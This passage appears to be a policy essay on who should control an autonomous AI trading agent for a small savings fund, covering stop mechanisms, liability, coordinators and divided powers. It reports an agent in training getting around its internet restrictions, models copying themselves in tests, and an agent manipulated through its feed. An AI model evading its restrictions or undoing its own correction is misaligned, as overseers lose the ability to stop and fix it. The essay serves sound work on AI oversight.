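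There are large gaps in the evidence that independent AI agents are close. Most benchmarks test isolated tasks, whereas an independent agent would have to keep earning money while platforms tried to ban it and strangers tried to trick it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports tests in which models could copy themselves on the same machine but couldn't complete the whole process on outside servers, partly because of identity checks. Results like these go out of date quickly.

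The fund's agent would reach the second level if its profits paid its bills. It wouldn't copy itself, but some of the measures that keep the company out, such as letting the agent move between machines, would make it harder to stop. An interviewee in Hu and colleagues' study pointed out that it's also very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't restart elsewhere. The members couldn't show that no copy of the agent remained, just as they couldn't for the company's old passwords.

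### Developers are strengthening their own stop buttons

While some builders were removing their own control over their agents, OpenAI spent 2026 making its models easier to stop. In November it introduced a system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output for that job. Once a monitor or a person orders a halt, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

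An incident in September shows that how quickly an agent is stopped depends on people as well as technology. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work as expected, staff were unsure whether they should end the run, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

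In August, OpenAI said that teams should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. It also estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

These examples support having a working stop button, but they don't show that the developer should be the one to press it. Control Room covers research, while OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models that customers use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group may review the company's safety decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both bodies belong to the same organisation.

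The fund could copy two features of the design. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers keep changing their experiment code. For the same reason, the fund should put its stop in the wallet, where a faulty version of the agent can't skip it. The members would also have to decide what the wallet does when it can't reach the stop service. If it refuses to pay, as Control Room would, anyone who can block the connection can freeze the fund. If it pays anyway, a thief can block the connection and then take the money. Refusing is safer as long as members can still withdraw.

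### Weighing theft against faults

Suppose the company has a 2% chance each year of stealing the whole fund, and the agent has a 5% chance each year of developing a serious fault. A fault costs 3% of the fund if the company can repair it and 30% if nobody can. Locking everyone out would save the members an average of 2% a year, but the extra losses from faults would be

0.05 × (30% − 3%) ≈ 1.4%.

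The members would be slightly better off. If faults were twice as likely, the extra losses would be 2.7%, and the members would do better to leave the company in control.

Suppose a coordinator can make the same repairs as the company, but more slowly, so that a fault costs 6% of the fund. Even with the higher fault rate, replacing the company with the coordinator adds 0.3% a year in losses from faults, so the members gain as long as the coordinator's chance of stealing the fund is below 1.7% a year. These numbers are invented, but they show that the arguments for and against removal conflict less than they seem to. The danger comes from having nobody who can correct the agent, and the members can avoid that by giving control to someone more trustworthy than the company, if they can find such a person.

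### Who answers for the harm

In a speech to AI researchers on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood and placed responsibility for their actions on their human creators, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. In his view, personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity".

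This is a strong objection to an agent that owns its own wallet and has no operator, but a weaker one to a coordinator made up of named people. In the same speech, the Pope called for independent oversight, decisions that people can examine and challenge, and remedies when AI causes harm. The Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* reports that he thought the principles were already known and the most urgent task was to find international institutions to apply them.

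Holding creators responsible for an agent becomes awkward once they have given up control of it. A company could fairly object to paying for a fault it was no longer allowed to fix. But if responsibility ended with control, a company that knew its agent was dangerous could escape the consequences by giving up control. One developer told Hu and colleagues that their team hadn't launched the token associated with their agent, but still considered itself legally responsible because it controlled whether the agent kept running.

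Courts have dealt with a related question in cases about Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the argument against its developers was based more on their continuing work to maintain the service than on their writing the original code. The dispute concerned the regulation of money transfers, so it's only a rough guide to other kinds of harm. But on similar reasoning, a coordinator that approved the fund's updates and paid for its servers might count as the operator.

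*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers giving agents a limited legal personality, much like a company's. An agent could then be sued, fined or required to carry insurance, but it would not have human rights. Because developers might use this to avoid liability, the paper proposes that courts be able to seize the agent's money and that people who enable or profit from an agent remain liable.

This would partly answer the Pope's concern, because a victim could sue the agent, but an agent with $50,000 can't pay for $5 million of damage. In the fund's case, the agent's money is the members' savings, so seizing it would punish forty people who may have had no part in the decision. The members should require both the company and the coordinator to carry insurance before the handover.

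### The AI as an employee

The most detailed institutional design, a 2026 working draft, treats the AI as a corrigible employee, meaning one willing to accept correction. It is meant for a future general-purpose AI that keeps learning and may have interests of its own. On the job, the AI does what its user asks without substituting its own judgement. If it objects, it can only quit and hand over the work cleanly. Off the job, it lives its own life and pays for it from its wages. The reasoning is that users can better trust cooperation from someone who was free to refuse.

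The design splits control among several parties. The developer trains the AI and gives it its first values, but the developer's right to edit the AI expires. The developer can recover its audited costs plus a regulated profit until a fixed deadline. The deadline is meant to prevent a problem seen in indentured labour, where employers kept the accounts and could make sure that the debt was never paid off.

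An oversight body then keeps the weights in a vault and controls changes to them. It can read a private conversation only if a safety monitor flags it. A separate host runs working copies of the AI at audited prices but can't edit them or choose their clients. The AI can move to another licensed host. It can't access its own weights, but it can choose to return to an earlier version of itself.

That last right conflicts with the aim of keeping the AI correctable. If the AI's values were faulty, they might lead it to undo the repair. The oversight body also has the weights, controls the updates and can tax the AI's income, so the design's guarantees depend on that body's good behaviour, despite the claim that they don't depend on anyone's.

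Its author leaves several questions open:

- How much monitoring is enough, and should it decrease as the AI earns trust?
- Should the AI ever be free of the oversight body, and if so, after five years or ten?
- May the developer also be a host?
- How can a developer protect its trade secrets when the AI moves to another host?
- What would keep the oversight body fair and stop anyone from capturing it?

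The physical attacks on enclaves suggest an answer to the third question. A developer that runs the machine can get around the hardware meant to keep it out, so the developer shouldn't be a host. The last question is the most serious because every other protection depends on the oversight body.

The fund could set an expiry date on the company's repair rights. The company might keep them for the first six months, when faults are most likely, while a cap on deposits limits how much it could steal. The rights would then end automatically, and the members could raise the cap.

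### Five possible coordinators

| Coordinator | Who appoints it | Who could capture it | Who is liable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | The company, unless the members insist on choosing | Whoever pays or can replace the trustee | The trustee, for breach of duty |
| Public authority | A government | Politicians, or the industry it supervises | The state, as far as the law allows |
| Group of key holders | Usually the company at first | Anyone who wins over enough of them | Unclear, unless they form a legal entity |
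| Token holders | Nobody; they buy their votes | A rich buyer, especially when few people vote | Unclear, and some voters may be anonymous |
| The agent itself | The developer, in effect, by training it | Whoever trained it or can deceive it | Nobody, unless the law names a person |

Truth Terminal's creator considered the first option, in the form of a charitable trust that would own the bot's assets and have trustees to guide it. Hu and colleagues, who report this, point out that it depends on the creator's cooperation, and a reckless creator wouldn't bother. One advantage of a trustee is that the members can identify and sue that person. But most trustees can't judge a code change, and one who relied on the company's engineers for advice would give the company back much of its influence.

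A public authority makes more sense for a model that millions of people use than for a fund with forty members. The authority could have the staff and legal powers to inspect a large developer, and courts could review its decisions. But a government can already stop an agent by making the supplier withdraw the underlying model, and giving it the right to alter the agent as well would concentrate more power in one place. For small agents, a government could license trustees and check their work.

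thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to form their own safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and welcomes this as a sign of cooperation. Such a body could write useful technical standards for handovers, but it would be a poor choice to decide whether one of these companies had really given up control, because the companies it supervised would have created it.

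A group of key holders can act faster than a public authority and may understand the code better. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees suggested that such a group could approve an agent's upgrades or freeze the agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that many organisations governed by token votes have a similar group, a small security council that can overturn a vote if it suspects fraud.

Token voting gives the most people a say, but voting power depends on wealth and many holders don't vote. If holders of only 25% of the tokens voted, someone with 13% of all tokens could outvote all the others. If the company's founders had kept that many tokens, they could win back control without breaking any rule.

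An agent that coordinates itself needs no committee, and nobody can bribe it with money for personal use, but people can deceive it. On Spore.fun, a platform where agents compete and reproduce, adversaries filled one agent's social-media feed with messages about a token until the agent believed it owned the token. An agent that could approve its own updates might accept a harmful one for similarly bad reasons. People also can't hold it to account in the usual ways, since it has nothing comparable to a career or liberty to lose.

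The best of these options for the fund is probably a small group of key holders, chosen by the members and organised as a legal entity with insurance. The group would have some technical skill, and the entity could be sued.

### The coordinator as the new controller

A coordinator must be able to examine the agent to verify that the company no longer controls it, and to block updates or stop payments to prevent the company from regaining control. It therefore needs some of the powers that made the company dangerous. The members could appoint a second body to supervise the coordinator, but that body would also need access to the agent, and someone would have to supervise it too.

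The problem isn't hopeless, because each new supervisor can have less power than the last. The company could write and release a new version of the agent on its own. A coordinator that can only approve or reject the company's proposals can obstruct a repair, but it can't steal the money unless someone first writes a version that steals it. Checking also requires less power than acting. If the source code, attestations and list of approved versions are public, any member can inspect them, and the coordinator needs no special access to them.

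Instead of adding more supervisors, the members can also rely on being able to leave. If they can always withdraw their savings, a coordinator that behaves badly ends up in control of an empty fund. This protects them only from abuse they notice in time. A coordinator that secretly favoured its own investments by half a percent a year might keep its members for a long time.

The members still have to trust something, such as the hardware or the people who count their votes. They should therefore compare what the company can do now with what a dishonest coordinator could do unnoticed.

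### Dividing the five powers

A common reply to the regress is that no single party needs all the powers. For the fund, assume that the agent runs an open model in an enclave at a cloud provider, and that the members elect five signers, at most one of whom works for the company. One possible division is:

| Power | Who has it | Limit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | An auditor chosen by the members | Sees the agent's notes and prompts after 30 days | The auditor learns the general strategy |
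| Instruct | Nobody from day to day | Standing instructions are part of the approved code | The agent obeys a stranger's message |
| Alter | The company proposes, and three signers approve | Members have 48 hours to withdraw first | The signers miss a harmful line or collude |
| Stop | Any one signer | The stop ends after 72 hours unless three signers extend it | A signer stops the agent at a bad moment |
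| Impersonate | Nobody | If the agent is silent for two weeks, the wallet returns the money to the members | Someone extracts the key from the hardware |

The limits matter because some powers are more dangerous in combination. A signer who could both read the agent's plans and stop it could see that it was about to sell a token, halt the agent, sell their own tokens at the higher price, and then let it continue. The auditor therefore shouldn't be a signer. The 30-day delay makes most of the notes useless for trading ahead of the agent, but it also means the auditor will discover some abuses a month late.

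Any three signers working with someone who can write code can defeat the division of powers, because they can use the power to alter the agent to recreate the other four powers. So the reply to the regress is only partly right. The members' main protection is the 48 hours they have to leave, and it works only if somebody reads the new code and warns them.

Who appoints the signers matters more than how many there are. Requiring three of five signatures protects the members only if the signers are independent. If one investor had secretly chosen all five, they might act together, and the members would then be no safer than with a single controller.

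Dividing the powers can also leave nobody feeling responsible, as in OpenAI's September incident. The fund should put one signer on duty at a time and, under a rule like OpenAI's, require that signer to stop the agent if they can't explain an alert within 30 minutes. Because the agent trades once an hour, this would often prevent a second bad trade. The duty signer's contract and insurance should cover a failure to act, and the company should remain liable for faults in the code it wrote.

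If each signer charged $4,000 a year and the auditor $30,000, the fund would pay $50,000 a year before insurance. That is 1% of a $5 million fund but 10% of a $500,000 one, and many funds earn less than 10% in a year. A small fund might do better to leave the company in charge, limit the size of each trade in the wallet, and let members withdraw whenever they like.
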